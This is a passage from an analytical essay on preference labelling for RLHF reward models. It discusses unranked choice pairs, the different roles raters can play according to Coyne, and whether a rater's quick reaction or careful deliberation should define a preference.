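The rule also leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a rater chooses the incomplete medicine answer in a hurry and the complete one after looking up the interaction. The rater has chosen each answer once, so neither is better under the rule. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the person choosing, and excluding the hurried choice would favour the complete answer. That exclusion seems easy to defend for the medicine, but it would be harder to defend if the rater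 had liked a joke at first and stopped liking it after an hour of analysis.

A reward model must score both answers even when the rule doesn't determine which is better. Engineers could leave such pairs out of training or label them as ties, but either choice affects what the model learns.

### Whose judgement a label records

Whether a preference for bullet points is an error also depends on why a developer asks raters at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and likes. Or they may have authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public. Applied to bullet points, these roles have quite different consequences:

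| Role of raters | What a shared liking for bullet points means | Suitable raters | Does disagreement suggest error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | An error if the designers want paragraphs | People who judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | An error if it affects judgements of accuracy | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about what people like | A finding about users | A sample that represents users | Not necessarily |
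| Authority | A decision that gives designers a reason to act | A random, representative group | Not necessarily |

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Those raters' preferences would count as noise if raters were standing in for designers who liked bullet points. But if the labels were meant to show what users want, they would be evidence that nearly a fifth of people want paragraphs, and filtering for agreement would remove it.

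Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. The InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. But their instructions called for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this does not specify whether a rater should apply company policy, community standards or personal judgement. In its early work, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A preference for long answers could therefore be a mistake in one dataset and a legitimate opinion in the other.

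Coyne recommends separate training procedures for separate qualities. Raters' judgements of factual accuracy would be treated as evidence about the facts, and a representative group's judgements of offensiveness as evidence about community standards. Style would mostly follow the designers' judgement, because there is no fact about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and because the company owns the product and has an interest in how it speaks. Coyne adds that raters may know customers' tastes better than designers do, so training for style could also combine the designers' judgement with raters' evidence about those tastes.

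The argument from ownership is about who may choose a style, not whether the choice serves users. Length is also hard to assign to one procedure. It is mainly a matter of style in the ounce example, but in the medicine example the shorter answer is shorter partly because it lacks the warning. A company could ask one group whether each answer contains everything the user needs and another group which answer they would rather read. It would still have to decide how much extra reading a warning justifies, and Coyne does not settle how to weight separate qualities.

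### The case against deliberation

Xing's standard is what a rater would think after processing all the relevant information, but thinking longer can change what people want as well as what they know. Simon et al. (2008) describe research in which people's preferences changed as they made decisions. A rater who compares two poems for an hour may come to value originality more, and the later taste isn't obviously the correct one.

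Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about self-control. Some people trust a choice made in advance, away from temptation, while others say that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and intellectualise it too much from a distance. For jokes, the quick reaction is arguably what matters, because most readers won't enjoy a joke that seems funny only after careful study.

Users read quickly too. Suppose a 600-word answer about the medicine has the warning at word 500. A user who reads 240 words a minute and stops after one minute never sees it. A rater with unlimited time would find the warning and might give the answer full credit, although it would not have protected that user. A short answer with the warning in its first sentence would be much better.

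Xing's definition can accommodate this, because how people read is relevant information. A careful rater could take as long as necessary to check an answer and then judge how well it would serve someone in a hurry. The rater could then credit brevity and clear layout for their real value without having to hurry.

What users like at first glance is not always good for them. A hurried user can be as impressed by the repetitive answer about the tap as a hurried rater, and Horter and colleagues warn that people may accept a model's answers with little questioning. A user who never learns that the short answer left out a drug interaction may be satisfied with it, so their satisfaction is not evidence that the answer was safe.
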